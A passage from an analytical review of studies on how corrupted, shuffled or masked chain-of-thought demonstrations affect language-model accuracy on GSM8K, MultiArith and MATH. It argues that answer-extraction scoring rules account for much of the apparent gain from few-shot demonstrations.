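|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | yes | yes | yes | 91.7 |
| Questions | no | yes | no | 73.8 |
| Rationales | no | no | yes | 43.8 |
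| Answers | yes | no | no | 17.0 |

On the same dataset, answer-only prompting, which gives demonstrations without rationales, scored 33.8%, and zero-shot chain-of-thought scored 78.7%. The prompt with shuffled answers therefore did only half as well as answer-only prompting. It had the lowest score of the three altered prompts, even though its reasoning was the best of the three and every question was still followed by a valid solution.

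The two prompts that did badly are the ones in which the answer does not follow from the rationale. Wrong answers alone don't explain the low scores, because shuffling the questions also makes every answer wrong for its question, and the model still scored 73.8%. Keeping the right answers doesn't help much either. Shuffling the rationales leaves each question with its correct answer, and the model scored 43.8%.

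The order in which a model writes suggests why. It produces a rationale, then the answer phrase, then a number. In intact demonstrations, that number is the result the rationale has just reached, so the model only has to repeat it. Invalid rationales that end correctly preserve this rule and corrupt only the earlier steps, which the model can do from its training anyway. Shuffled answers leave the reasoning intact but break the rule, and they offer no other rule for choosing the number. A model that continues this pattern may solve the problem correctly and then write something else after "The answer is", which is the only part the scoring program reads.

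Zhang and colleagues similarly suggest that such demonstrations might teach a model to predict answers without any basis. They do not report how often the model's working reached the right number before it stated a wrong one, which would test this directly. The damage also seems to depend on the type of contradiction. In Wang and colleagues' prompt with incoherent numbers, the final answers disagree with the last sentence of the rationale but appear in an earlier equation, and the prompt kept 62% of the gain.

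### Harder tasks and unfamiliar ones

Critics objected that these results came from a few fairly easy tasks. In *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains*, Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues (2023) responded by testing Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code, on BIG-Bench Hard, 23 tasks on which earlier language models had not beaten the average human rater. For each task, they wrote three demonstrations with invalid rationales and correct answers. One rationale simplifies a logical expression on the grounds that English does not allow multiple negatives. Averaged over the tasks, Codex did best with valid rationales, slightly worse with invalid ones, and worst with answer-only prompts.

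While preparing the prompts, Schaeffer and colleagues also found logical errors in the published demonstrations for at least three of the tasks. In one arithmetic example, −41 changes to −61 partway through, but the product is still 123, the correct result for −41 times −3. The prompts' creators confirmed the errors. Earlier researchers had measured large gains with these demonstrations without noticing that some were invalid.

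Although the experiment covered 23 tasks, its evidence is limited because results varied greatly between tasks and only one model was tested. The printed example of an invalid prompt also still contains much useful guidance. It opens with "Let's think step by step" and correctly states the order in which to evaluate logical operators before the reasoning goes wrong. Without a zero-shot chain-of-thought baseline, it is unclear whether the invalid demonstrations helped more than an instruction like "Let's think step by step" would have on its own. The GSM8K experiment also lacks this baseline.

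Invalid steps reduce accuracy far more when the model has not already mastered the method. *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?* (Zhou, Tao and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 on addition in base 9. The model scored 7.2% without demonstrations and 46.4% with three clean ones, so most of its accuracy came from the demonstrations.

The team then inserted sentences into the rationales and left the correct steps, the questions and the answers unchanged. Some insertions were true but irrelevant, such as the names of the five oceans. Others were calculations the method didn't need, such as "5 + 9 = 14". A clean rationale has eight steps, and the noisy versions had two, four or six insertions. The table gives averages over those three levels and the results of shuffling the parts of clean demonstrations.

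| Demonstrations (GPT-3.5, %) | Base 9 | Base 11 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.2 | 5.5 |
| Clean | 46.4 | 23.9 |
| Questions shuffled | 45.5 | 24.8 |
| Answers shuffled | 35.7 | 21.1 |
| Rationales shuffled | 34.5 | 21.6 |
| Irrelevant sentences added | 32.1 | 14.5 |
| Inaccurate steps added | 13.1 | 8.1 |

In base 9, demonstrations with inaccurate steps kept only 15% of the gain from clean demonstrations, even though each rationale still contained the complete correct method. With six inaccurate steps inserted, accuracy fell to 6.0%, below the score without demonstrations. Accuracy also fell from 11.3% with one such demonstration to 5.7% with five, while with clean demonstrations it rose from 24.8% to 50.5%. Google's Gemini-Pro, a more capable model, scored 88.0% in base 9 with clean rationales but lost 66.8 points when they contained four inaccurate steps. Its loss could be larger than GPT-3.5's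 because it had gained more from the clean demonstrations.

The model kept 70% of its gain when the rationales were shuffled. A shuffled rationale belongs to a different sum but is still a correct example of base-9 addition, so the model appears to have learned the procedure from the rationales whether or not they matched their questions. The teaching account predicts this result, which differs from what Wang and colleagues saw on GSM8K, where the model could already subtract.

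Shuffled answers were also much less harmful here than in the MultiArith experiment. The models, tasks and number of demonstrations all differ, but the prompt format may explain part of the gap. In Zhou and colleagues' printed example, the rationale ends with "So the answer is 154", and a separate answer line repeats the number. If the shuffled prompts kept that closing sentence, each demonstration still included an answer that followed from its rationale.

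### Demonstrations that a model writes itself

Hand-made errors are artificial, so their effects may differ from those of mistakes that occur in practice. Zhang and colleagues studied shuffling because they wanted text-davinci-002 to write its own demonstrations. Their method, Auto-CoT, groups the test questions by similarity, takes a typical question from each group, and prompts the model to solve it with "Let's think step by step". Nobody corrects the solutions, but the method discards any arithmetic solution whose final answer doesn't appear in its rationale, because that mismatch had proved so harmful.

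On GSM8K, an average of 1.7 of the eight demonstrations were wrong, and the model scored 47.9%, compared with 46.9% with hand-written demonstrations. In one of the published demonstrations, 100 customers enter a store on the first day and 150 on the second, and the total over three days is 500. The answer given for the third day is 500 instead of 250. On MultiArith, accuracy did not fall much even when half of the demonstrations were wrong.

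That tolerance depended on the demonstrations being varied. Another test used 128 MultiArith problems that the model had got wrong without demonstrations. When shown its own solutions to the most similar questions, the model still failed on 46.9% of the problems, compared with 25.8% when the demonstrations were chosen at random. In one problem, it had to work out how long a chef would need to cook the rest of his potatoes. The similar demonstrations had calculated the time for all the potatoes, and the model repeated the mistake, answering 135 minutes instead of 63. It answered correctly with random demonstrations.

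Several errors of the same kind amount to a consistent wrong method, and the model followed it, much as larger models follow consistently flipped labels. The invalid rationales by Wang and colleagues contained no such method. On GSM8K, where the similar questions came with correct human-written solutions, they worked slightly better than random ones, so similarity itself was not the problem.

Li, Wang and Li (2023), in *Are Human-Generated Demonstrations Necessary for In-Context Learning?*, had the model write the questions as well. For each test problem, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 first wrote a few similar problems with solutions and then used them as its demonstrations.

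| Accuracy (%) | GPT-3.5, GSM8K | GPT-3.5, MATH | GPT-4, GSM8K | GPT-4, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot chain-of-thought | 73.4 | 31.7 | 86.7 | 32.6 |
| Human-made demonstrations | 77.4 | 31.2 | 92.0 | 42.3 |
| Self-written demonstrations | 77.0 | 33.5 | 92.1 | 41.9 |

Li and colleagues checked for errors in the demonstrations GPT-3.5 was given for 20 GSM8K questions it answered correctly and 20 it answered incorrectly. All five demonstrations were right for 13 of the correctly answered questions but for only two of the others. If those rates hold for the whole test set, about half of the prompts contained at least one wrong demonstration, yet accuracy almost matched that with human-made demonstrations.

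We can't conclude from the counts of 13 and two that wrong demonstrations cause wrong answers, although Li and colleagues attribute the failures partly to them. The model wrote its demonstrations to resemble the test problem, so on a type of problem it handles badly, it would tend to produce both bad demonstrations and a bad answer. When wrong demonstrations preceded a correct answer, their errors were often in the arithmetic, the wording of the invented question or the extraction of the answer, rather than the logic.

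Wang and colleagues' invalid demonstrations led to correct answers on 62 problems that the intact ones did not, but this is not evidence about validity, because differences on that scale can arise between any two sets of demonstrations. Wang and colleagues took the 62 problems as further evidence that validity has little to do with output quality. Their intact and invalid prompts gave opposite results on 24.5% of problems. Li and colleagues' self-written and human-made prompts gave opposite results on about 22%, even though their overall scores were within half a point of each other.

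### Wrong answers in newer models

The closest thing to an update is *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which tested open models from 2024 such as Llama 3.1 8B. It used two types of faulty demonstration for GSM8K. One has a correct rationale but a random number as its final answer. The other has the correct final answer, but its rationale swaps plus with minus and times with divided by, so the grove problem's "21 − 15 = 6" would become "21 + 15 = 6".

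Neither fault made much difference with four or five demonstrations, but each cut accuracy roughly in half with 40. The earlier experiments used at most eight demonstrations, so they may have understated how much faulty content can influence a model when there is enough of it. Yang and colleagues interpret the trend as models relying less on prior knowledge and more on the examples in the prompt as the number of examples grows.

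They also tested a task in which the model tracks whether a coin is heads up and answers yes or no. Wrong answers in the demonstrations reduced accuracy more sharply on this task than on GSM8K, because the model learned to give the opposite answer. The wrong answers for GSM8K were random numbers, which gave the model no such rule to learn.

The small loss with a few wrong answers conflicts with the drop to 17.0% that Zhang and colleagues found with shuffled answers, since both designs pair a valid rationale with an answer that does not follow from it. Newer models have probably had much more training on worked solutions, and like Flan-PaLM they may state the result they have reached regardless of what the demonstrations do. This is a guess, because nobody seems to have run both designs on the same model.

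No published tests from 2025 or 2026 appear to put wrong final answers into MATH demonstrations, or into GSM8K demonstrations for reasoning models. Related experiments have mixed results. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, readily adopted wrong labels in film-review demonstrations and wrote longer reasoning when many of the labels were wrong. *MIR-Bench* (2025) gave 15 models tasks that required inferring a pattern from examples. With 64 examples, performance dropped only slightly when fewer than one in eight had a wrong answer, and it remained decent when three-quarters did. Other recent work, such as *No Need for Explanations* (2025), shows models wrong answers alongside correct ones, which is a different test because the right answer stays in the prompt.

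### Flawed solutions as training data

Worked solutions can also serve as training data, which changes the model's weights. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on about 4,600 long solutions by a reasoning model and compared several ways of corrupting them. Averaged over four mathematics benchmarks, the model scored 54.2% before this training, 66.3% after training on correct solutions, and 63.1% after training on solutions that all reached wrong answers. Most of the 3.2-point gap between the last two scores comes from three problems on a 30-problem competition exam. Replacing 70% of the digits with random ones still left the average at 62.0%, but replacing all of them reduced it to 2.7%. Shuffling the steps of every solution lowered the average to 56.1%, which removed most of the benefit, and replacing the steps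 with ones from other problems lowered it to 44.5%, well below the score before training. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in prompts, where disorder and irrelevance also did more harm than invalid steps. However, the solutions with wrong answers come from a strong model that made a mistake somewhere, and most of their steps may well be sound.

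## Replacing questions and answers with "xxx" on GSM8K

A model can ignore the errors in a demonstration with wrong steps and still pick up the subject, layout and length of the working. Erasing the content removes these cues too. Some ablations erase only one element, for example by replacing numbers with Greek letters, but Cheng and colleagues (*Findings of EMNLP*, November 2025) replaced whole questions and solutions with the string "xxx". They interpret the results as confirming the view that only format matters.

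Their study tested Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion, two Gemma 2 models and Ministral-8B on the full GSM8K test set. They chose instruction-tuned versions because untuned ones often repeated themselves or ignored the instruction. All models used *greedy decoding*, which always picks the most probable next token. Since the same prompt then always gives the same output, they report single scores without a standard deviation.

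Each prompt contained the eight demonstrations by Wei and colleagues. An instruction to reason step by step and box the result followed each of the nine questions, including the test question, and every version of the ablation kept it. The grove demonstration took these forms, with the wording shortened here.

| Version | Question | Rationale | Closing sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | A grove has 15 trees, and later 21. How many did the workers plant? | 21 − 15 = 6 | So the answer is 6 |
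| Replace_Q | xxx | 21 − 15 = 6 | So the answer is 6 |
| Replace_QA | xxx | xxx | So the answer is 6 |
| Replace_All | xxx | xxx | xxx |

Replace_QA keeps the closing sentence, which Cheng and colleagues write as "So the answer is ...". The table is based on the assumption that the number is kept too.

Accuracy fell from Replace_Q to Replace_QA and again to Replace_All, which scored about the same as a prompt with no demonstrations. Cheng and colleagues describe this order in their text without giving exact scores for the altered prompts.

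In Replace_All, each of the eight demonstrations shows an instruction to reason in steps, followed by "xxx" with no steps and no boxed answer. A model that copied them would write "xxx" and score zero. These models followed the instruction instead, and the meaningless text did not noticeably lower their scores. The falls in accuracy therefore probably come from losing something useful in the demonstrations, not from the placeholders interfering.

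### How the scoring program found the answer

The models' lower scores may have had little to do with their ability to solve problems. A GSM8K reference answer is a single number, while a model's output is a paragraph or more, so a program has to pick one number out of the text. Cheng and colleagues found that open-source evaluation frameworks such as OpenCompass typically take the last one. Such a script first removes anything the model wrote after starting a new question of its own, then compares the last remaining number with the reference answer, even if that number isn't the model's answer to the problem.

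The rule works if the solution ends with its answer, but a model may keep writing after it boxes its answer. In one of the study's examples, the model had to find how fast Marissa must walk the remaining distance. It boxed the correct answer, 6, but the script extracted 12 and marked the solution wrong.

Three invented endings for the grove problem show how the choice of rule matters. The working before them could be identical.

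| Ending | Last number | Number in the box |
|---|---|---|
| "They planted 6 trees, which brings the grove to 21," with the 6 in a box | 21, wrong | 6, right |
| "So the answer is 6," with the 6 in a box | 6, right | 6, right |
| "So the answer is 6," without a box | 6, right | none, wrong |

Intact demonstrations end like the second row. If a model would otherwise end its answer like the first row, copying the demonstrations' closing sentence turns a failure into a success without changing its working.

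Cheng and colleagues changed the script to read the number in the box and rescored the zero-shot outputs with it. Zero-shot prompting then beat every few-shot setting in their main comparison. They give exact figures for the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-72B.

| Qwen2.5-72B on GSM8K | Instruction-tuned | Base |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, last number | 91.58% | 84.69% |
| Zero-shot, number in the box | 95.83% | 90.27% |
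| Eight demonstrations | 95.75% | 90.52% |
| Apparent gain from demonstrations | 4.17 points | 5.83 points |
| Gain after the correction | −0.08 points | 0.25 points |

For the tuned model, the new rule recovered 56 of the 1,319 problems, and the apparent advantage of demonstrations became a deficit of one problem. The base model kept an advantage of a quarter of a point, well within the noise. Nearly all of the apparent benefit of demonstrations for this model on GSM8K came from the scoring rule.

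The main comparison may slightly understate the benefit of demonstrations, because Cheng and colleagues applied the corrected rule only to zero-shot outputs. If the old rule also missed some correct answers after demonstrations, the few-shot scores are too low. In later comparisons, they applied the corrected rule to all outputs, and strong models still gained little or nothing from demonstrations.

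Other scoring faults were rare. The team read outputs by hand and found one model that answered "100 cents" where the reference was one dollar, and another that wrote "2:00" instead of 2. Overlong output caused at most two errors in any setting they counted.

Kojima and colleagues extracted the answer with a second prompt, "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", which the model had to complete. For other tasks, the prompt listed the permitted answers, such as "Yes or No". Like a change of scoring rule, this prompt comes after the reasoning and can't improve it, whereas a demonstration comes before the reasoning and can affect both the solution and its presentation.

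### What the falling scores can mean

Every score in the "xxx" ablation comes from the old last-number rule. Each one therefore combines two quantities:

**measured accuracy ≈ s × e**

*s* is the share of problems the model solves, and *e* is the share of correct solutions from which the script extracts the right number. The formula ignores wrong solutions that happen to end in the right number. For the tuned Qwen2.5-72B without demonstrations, *s* is about 95.8% and the measured accuracy was 91.6%, so *e* is about 95.6%, which means the old rule missed roughly one correct answer in 23.

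Suppose an altered prompt lowers the measured accuracy from 95% to 90%. The model might still solve 96% of the problems while *e* drops from 99% to 94%, or *e* might stay at 99% while *s* drops from 96% to 91%. The measured accuracy would be about the same either way, but the model's reasoning would have worsened only in the second case.

For strong models, answer extraction alone could account for all the drops in score. Qwen2.5-72B scores 4.17 points higher with intact demonstrations than in the uncorrected zero-shot setting, and correcting the scoring rule alone raises its zero-shot score by 4.25 points. If Replace_All returns such a model to its uncorrected zero-shot score, the drop is about as large as the scoring error. This is good evidence for the format account, but it is indirect because nobody has published the ablation with corrected scores. Some weaker models in the study, such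 as Llama 2 7B, still benefited from demonstrations after the correction, so replacing the content could also make their reasoning worse.

Replace_QA scores lower than Replace_Q, which is hard to reconcile with a strict version of the format account. Both prompts keep the closing sentence, so if demonstrations only taught the model how to end its answer, replacing the rationale with "xxx" should not change the score. Cheng and colleagues reply that the model needs to see the full structure of an answer. This is plausible, since it is clearer where the closing sentence belongs when it follows some arithmetic than when it follows "xxx". But the score would also fall if the model had lost useful guidance on how to reason. Cheng and colleagues themselves suggest that demonstrations can push Ministral-8B towards overly simple reasoning, which would mean that demonstrations affect how it reasons,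 even if harmfully.

These replacements don't test whether correct answers matter, because they don't introduce any errors into the demonstrations. Replace_Q removes the question but keeps a valid rationale that leads to the final answer, 6. Replace_QA also removes the rationale, so nothing in the demonstration supports the 6.

Wrong content can affect a model very differently from missing content. In Zhang and colleagues' MultiArith experiment, answers that contradicted their rationales left the model far below its zero-shot chain-of-thought score, whereas Replace_All only returned models to their zero-shot scores. The two experiments used different models and tasks, but an erased answer at least gives a model nothing to imitate.

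### When better format also means better solutions

A change of format can also help a model solve more problems. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts each problem many times and rewarded attempts become more likely. The reward normally depends on a correct final answer. In one variant, they rewarded every attempt from which a program could parse a final answer, right or wrong.

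They tested the model on MATH500, a set of 500 problems from MATH.

| Training on 1,209 problems | MATH500 accuracy | Outputs with a boxed answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0% | 60% |
| Reward for format only | 65.0% | 94% |
| Reward for correct answers | 73.6% | 100% |

The format reward raised accuracy by 29.0 points, about three-quarters of the 37.6-point gain from rewarding correct answers. Training on a single problem gave almost the same results, 65.4% with the format reward and 72.8% with the correctness reward. Twenty training steps that only encouraged more varied output, with no reward for answers, raised accuracy to 63.4%, and the team suspects that this gain also comes from format.

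The untrained model does not appear to have been reaching the right answers and failing to box them, although these figures resemble the GSM8K scoring problem on a larger scale. Yiping Wang and colleagues used another model, QwQ-32B, to check whether each output contained the correct answer anywhere, boxed or not. By that standard the untrained model scored 35.8%, compared with 36.0% from the ordinary scoring program. The two methods disagreed on only 4.2% of the problems, and the disagreements nearly cancelled out.

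A better scoring rule would therefore have recovered almost nothing. The trained model reached correct answers that the untrained model had not reached in any form, probably because many of the outputs without a box never arrived at an answer, so a reward for any readable answer favoured solutions that ran to the end. The format reward and the change of script for Qwen2.5-72B both produced "format effects", but the reward raised *s* in the formula above, whereas the change of script affected only *e*, so only its effect was a measurement error.

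Format does not explain all the improvement either. The team tracked both boxed answers and accuracy while the model trained on one problem with the correctness reward.

| Training step | Outputs with a box | Accuracy, scoring program | Accuracy, QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.6% | 36.0% | 35.8% |
| 20 | 83.6% | 53.8% | 57.2% |
| 60 | 97.4% | 69.8% | 70.6% |
| 1,860 | 94.2% | 74.0% | 74.6% |

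Most of the accuracy gain came in the first 60 steps, when the share of boxed answers also rose. Accuracy then rose another four points while that share fell slightly, which suggests that the reasoning itself improved somewhat.

The same team also put solved problems in the prompt. One demonstration, about wind pressure on a sail, raised the untrained model's MATH500 score from 36.0% to 59.0%. This increase is nearly four-fifths of the gain from training with the format reward. The four standard demonstrations from Qwen's evaluation code raised the score to 49.8%, but the first of these alone gave 34.6%, slightly below the score with no demonstration.

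Such large differences between single demonstrations are hard to explain if any solved example works as well as any other, unless the layouts differed in some way that mattered. A good demonstration can also come from a problem with an inaccurate reference answer. For the sail problem, the dataset gives the wind speed as 12.8, but the exact value, the cube root of 2,048, rounds to 12.7.

### Answer lines in studies that corrupt reasoning

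An answer line can distort an ablation through the way a scoring program extracts answers, and also when the model itself takes its answer from that line. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) gave models a GSM8K question with a finished solution and asked for the answer. Unlike a few-shot demonstration, this solution was for the question the model had to answer.

Garcia corrupted the first, middle or last third of each solution by swapping arithmetic operations and adding one to the numbers. Corrupting the last third lowered Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy from 97% to 21%, while corrupting either of the other thirds had no effect. The last third also contains a line such as "The answer is 24", which the corruption changed too, so the drop does not by itself show that the final steps of reasoning matter most.

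When Garcia removed the answer line and kept the rest of the reasoning, corrupting the last third lowered accuracy only from 96% to 92%, a loss of 4 points instead of 76. Garcia reports the sample size for the 76-point loss as 100 problems in one place and 300 in another, but the gap between the two losses is far too large for this to matter. A similar test used 100 MATH problems and a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Corrupting the last third lowered accuracy by 63 points when the solution ended in a boxed answer and by 3 points when it did not.

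A second experiment varied the reasoning and the answer line separately, with 300 problems in each combination. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B.

| | Correct answer line | Wrong answer line |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reasoning | 100% | 40% |
| Corrupted reasoning | 95% | 2% |

Garcia concludes that the answer line matters far more than the reasoning. A wrong answer line lowered the score by 60 points when the reasoning was correct and by 93 when it was corrupted. But corrupting the reasoning lowered the score by 5 points when the answer line was correct and by 38 when it was wrong. The model could therefore do without good reasoning only when it had a correct answer to copy. The larger Qwen3-8B showed the same pattern, with losses of 1 and 31 points from corrupted reasoning.

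Larger models gave the correct answer more often despite wrong answer lines. When correct reasoning came with a wrong answer line, three models with about 7 billion parameters each gave the correct answer at most 2% of the time. Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters, did so 39% of the time, and Qwen2.5-32B did so 94%.

Garcia's study also had extraction problems, because Qwen2.5-7B often wrote the expected number with a minus sign. The model followed the wrong answer line in 30% of cases if the minus sign counts as part of the answer, and in all cases if it is ignored. Its accuracy was zero either way.

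Some of the minus signs came from the filler text that replaced the answer line. With the filler "Let me verify this computation", 94 of 100 answers from this model had the wrong sign, and accuracy on uncorrupted solutions was 6%. With "The calculation above gives the result", accuracy was 27%. Even a placeholder with no mathematical content can evidently change a model's behaviour. Replace_All with "xxx" scored about as well as no demonstrations, which is somewhat reassuring, but that result also depends on the old scoring rule.

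The copying effect may not carry over to few-shot prompts. Qwen2.5-7B followed the wrong answer in 59% of cases when it was at the end of the solution, but in only 2% when Garcia moved it to a header before the question. Demonstrations also come before the test question, and their answers belong to other problems.

The design flaw carries over to experiments that corrupt the end of a demonstration, because they may change the answer line along with the reasoning. This happened in the test by Wang, Min and colleagues, where putting random numbers in the rationales also made the demonstrations' final answers wrong.

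### Separating extraction from reasoning

Rescoring the existing outputs with a corrected answer extractor would be the simplest way to find out what the "xxx" ablation measured. If all versions then matched corrected zero-shot prompting, the drops in accuracy would be due to extraction. If the drops stayed the same size, erasing the content would have made the reasoning worse. A partial recovery would mean that both had happened.

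The boxed-number rule slightly favors intact demonstrations, because they show the model a box and Replace_All demonstrations do not. After Replace_All, a model might solve a problem but leave its answer unboxed. Using a judge like QwQ-32B, which accepts a correct answer anywhere in the output, would avoid this. So would adding Kojima and colleagues' second prompt after every solution in every condition.

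Rescoring would still not show what the answer phrase contributes by itself, because the ablation is cumulative and erases the answer phrase only after the question and rationale are gone. Compared with the design of Garcia's second experiment, it lacks a condition that erases only the answer phrase.

| | Closing sentence kept | Closing sentence erased |
|---|---|---|
| Question and rationale kept | Intact | Missing |
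| Question and rationale erased | Replace_QA | Replace_All |

In the missing condition, the grove demonstration would stop at "21 − 15 = 6". If the closing sentence only helps the scoring program, removing it should lower accuracy under the last-number rule but not when a judge scores the answers. If accuracy stayed high under both scoring methods, the rationale would be enough to show the model how to finish.

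Testing whether correctness matters requires demonstrations with wrong content rather than erased content, such as those by Yang and colleagues that end a correct rationale with a random number. The scoring would then need to record both the result the model's working reaches and the final answer it states for each test problem. This would distinguish a model that had learned to reason badly from one that had learned only to give a wrong final answer after correct working. A program that takes the last number in the output would count both failures as the same.

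## Noisy examples against no examples on GSM8K and MATH

The scores in the "xxx" ablation reflect both how well a model solves a problem and how well it presents the answer. In the rest of their study, Cheng and colleagues applied the corrected scoring to prompts with and without demonstrations, so any remaining gain from demonstrations should come mostly from better solutions. They damaged the solutions inside the demonstrations and also compared intact demonstrations with none. They conclude that strong models tend to ignore the demonstrations, but the scores support only the weaker claim that these models could do without them.

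### Damaging the solutions

The noise test used the Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters on GSM8K and MATH. Some prompts had traditional demonstrations with short solutions, while others had solutions written by a stronger model, either Qwen2.5-Max or DeepSeek-R1. R1's solutions are long, so the prompts that used them had four demonstrations instead of eight.

Cheng and colleagues tested each kind of demonstration intact and damaged in three ways. The table shows each type of damage applied to the end of the grove solution.

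| Version | Question | End of the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | kept | 21 − 15 = 6. So the answer is 6 |
| Half the tokens masked | kept | 21 XXX 15 XXX 6. XXX the XXX is XXX |
| Words shuffled | kept | is 15 So = answer 6. 21 the 6 − |
| All words masked | kept | XXX XXX XXX XXX XXX and so on |

Noise in the examples did not significantly lower accuracy in most settings. Cheng and colleagues infer that the models' scores with examples reflect what the models can already do without them.

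In the printed examples of damaged prompts, only the solutions change and the questions remain readable. Even a prompt with fully masked solutions therefore contains several typical problems, each with an instruction to reason step by step and box the result. Replace_Q in the earlier ablation instead hid the question and kept the solution.

Half-masking also leaves many clues. If it hides each final answer with a probability of one half, it has a 1 in 256 chance of hiding all eight. Shuffling removes no words. In one printed example, R1 calculates how long Kalinda and her mother need for a 360-piece puzzle. The shuffled version has no readable sentences, but it keeps all the numbers and R1's many uses of "Hmm" and "Okay".

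Even so, the Qwen2.5 models tolerate disordered rationales better than text-davinci-002 did in 2022. Text-davinci-002 lost about three-quarters of its gain when Wang, Min and colleagues shuffled the numbers and phrases in each rationale. Shuffling every word is harsher, but it did little harm to the Qwen2.5 models.

### Intact demonstrations against none

The standard eight demonstrations might be a poor choice for these models, so Cheng and colleagues drew new ones from each benchmark's training set using seven selection methods.

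| Method | What it selects |
|---|---|
| Random | Any solved problems |
| TopK | The problems most similar to the test question |
| Complexity-based | Solutions with more steps |
| Fast-Votek | A diverse set |
| DPP | A set that is both diverse and of high quality |
| MMR | Problems similar to the test question but unlike those already chosen |
| EXPLORA | The best-scoring set, judged without the model's own confidence |

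DPP measures diversity with the determinant of a matrix of similarities. For two equally good demonstrations with similarity *r*, the determinant is 1 − *r*², so it is 0 for duplicates and 1 for unrelated problems.

With eight demonstrations, none of the methods reliably beat zero-shot chain-of-thought. Few-shot accuracy was about the same or lower for most models on both benchmarks. Llama 3.1 8B did slightly better with demonstrations, which Cheng and colleagues attributed to chance.

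They then varied the number of demonstrations for Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-72B. On GSM8K, complexity-based selection with four or six demonstrations beat zero-shot prompting by only about 0.2 points. On MATH, nearly every few-shot setting did worse than zero-shot.

Solutions from Qwen2.5-Max and R1, used as demonstrations, generally worked better than the standard eight. A few of these prompts beat zero-shot, such as six Qwen2.5-Max demonstrations for Qwen2.5-72B on MATH. But the gains were small, and the models did not imitate R1's self-checking.

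The advantage of the stronger solutions is some evidence against the claim that models ignore the content of demonstrations. If models ignored content, better solutions could help only through features such as length or layout. Comparing fully masked Qwen2.5-Max solutions with fully masked traditional ones would help separate these explanations, since masking removes the content but can preserve the length.

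The largest published exception concerns the base version of Qwen2.5-72B.

| Qwen2.5-72B on MATH | Instruction-tuned | Base |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 81.64% | 70.60% |
| Eight demonstrations | 81.30% | 75.82% |
| Gain from demonstrations | −0.34 points | 5.22 points |

With demonstrations, the tuned model solved 17 fewer of the 5,000 MATH problems, while the base model solved 261 more. On GSM8K, the base model gained only a quarter of a point after the scoring correction. It may need more guidance on harder problems, or it may fail to box its answers to them more often. Cheng and colleagues mention both that base models rely more on demonstrations and that some scoring bias remains for these models, but these scores can't show how much each contributes.

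### How large a gap has to be

Greedy decoding removes the variation between runs of the same prompt, but the test problems are still a sample, and a model would score somewhat differently on another sample of the same kind. For an accuracy *p* on *n* problems, the standard error is

**SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)**

At 90% accuracy on GSM8K's 1,319 problems, the standard error is about 0.8 points. A lead of 0.2 points is about three problems, too few to show a real difference. With seven selection methods and several prompt sizes, a few such leads should turn up by chance.

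On MATH, each of the tuned 72B model's scores has a standard error of about 0.55 points. Treating the two scores as independent gives a standard error of 0.8 points for the difference, so the 0.34-point loss could easily be chance. The base model's gain of 5.22 points is about six standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be chance.

For each model, every few-shot setting on MATH is compared with the same zero-shot score on the same test problems, so the many small losses together are weaker evidence of harm than they look. If that zero-shot score were half a point too high by chance, every few-shot setting would look half a point worse. The results are therefore good evidence that demonstrations bring these models no large benefit, but much weaker evidence that they do harm.

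### Equal scores with different errors

Two prompts can have the same accuracy without producing the same answers. Cheng and colleagues compared the GSM8K problems that Llama 3.1 8B got wrong with zero-shot prompting and with eight demonstrations. The model got 91 problems wrong under both prompts, another 92 only with zero-shot prompting, and another 91 only with demonstrations.

| | Right with eight demonstrations | Wrong with eight demonstrations |
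|---|---|---|
| **Right zero-shot** | 1,045 | 91 |
| **Wrong zero-shot** | 92 | 91 |

Accuracy is 86.1% without demonstrations and 86.2% with them, a difference of one problem. However, the model went from right to wrong or the reverse on 183 problems, or 14% of the test set. Demonstrations removed half of the zero-shot errors and introduced almost as many new ones. Cheng and colleagues found similar patterns in other models, including Qwen2.5-7B.

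These counts also give a better standard error for the difference, because they compare the two prompts problem by problem. When the two kinds of change are about equally common, it is roughly the square root of their total divided by the number of problems:

**SE of the difference ≈ √(92 + 91) / 1,319 ≈ 1.0 point**

The 95% interval for the effect of demonstrations on this model runs from about −1.9 to +2.1 points, so although the scores are nearly tied, demonstrations could still help or hurt by about two points.

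Cheng and colleagues suggest that demonstrations subtly shift the model's internal activations and how it works through a problem. They regard this as an unavoidable bias that rarely changes total accuracy much. That view is reasonable for choosing a prompt, but it is hard to reconcile with calling the demonstrations "ignored", because a model that ignored them entirely would have made the same errors with and without them.

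The changed answers don't show that the model used the content of the demonstrations either, since rewording the instruction or adding a page of unrelated text might change just as many. Testing this would require the error overlap between intact and fully masked demonstrations, and a control for how many answers change after a trivial edit. The published overlaps compare zero-shot prompting with various intact demonstrations.

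Other benchmarks in the same study give stronger evidence that the models react to demonstrations. CommonsenseQA tests everyday knowledge, and the second benchmark uses logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test.

| Accuracy (%) | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA, zero-shot | 79.9 | 84.6 | 84.9 |
| CommonsenseQA, seven demonstrations | 25.1 | 48.6 | 81.2 |
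| LSAT logical reasoning, zero-shot | 60.1 | 83.7 | 84.7 |
| LSAT logical reasoning, few-shot | 16.1 | 8.6 | 41.6 |

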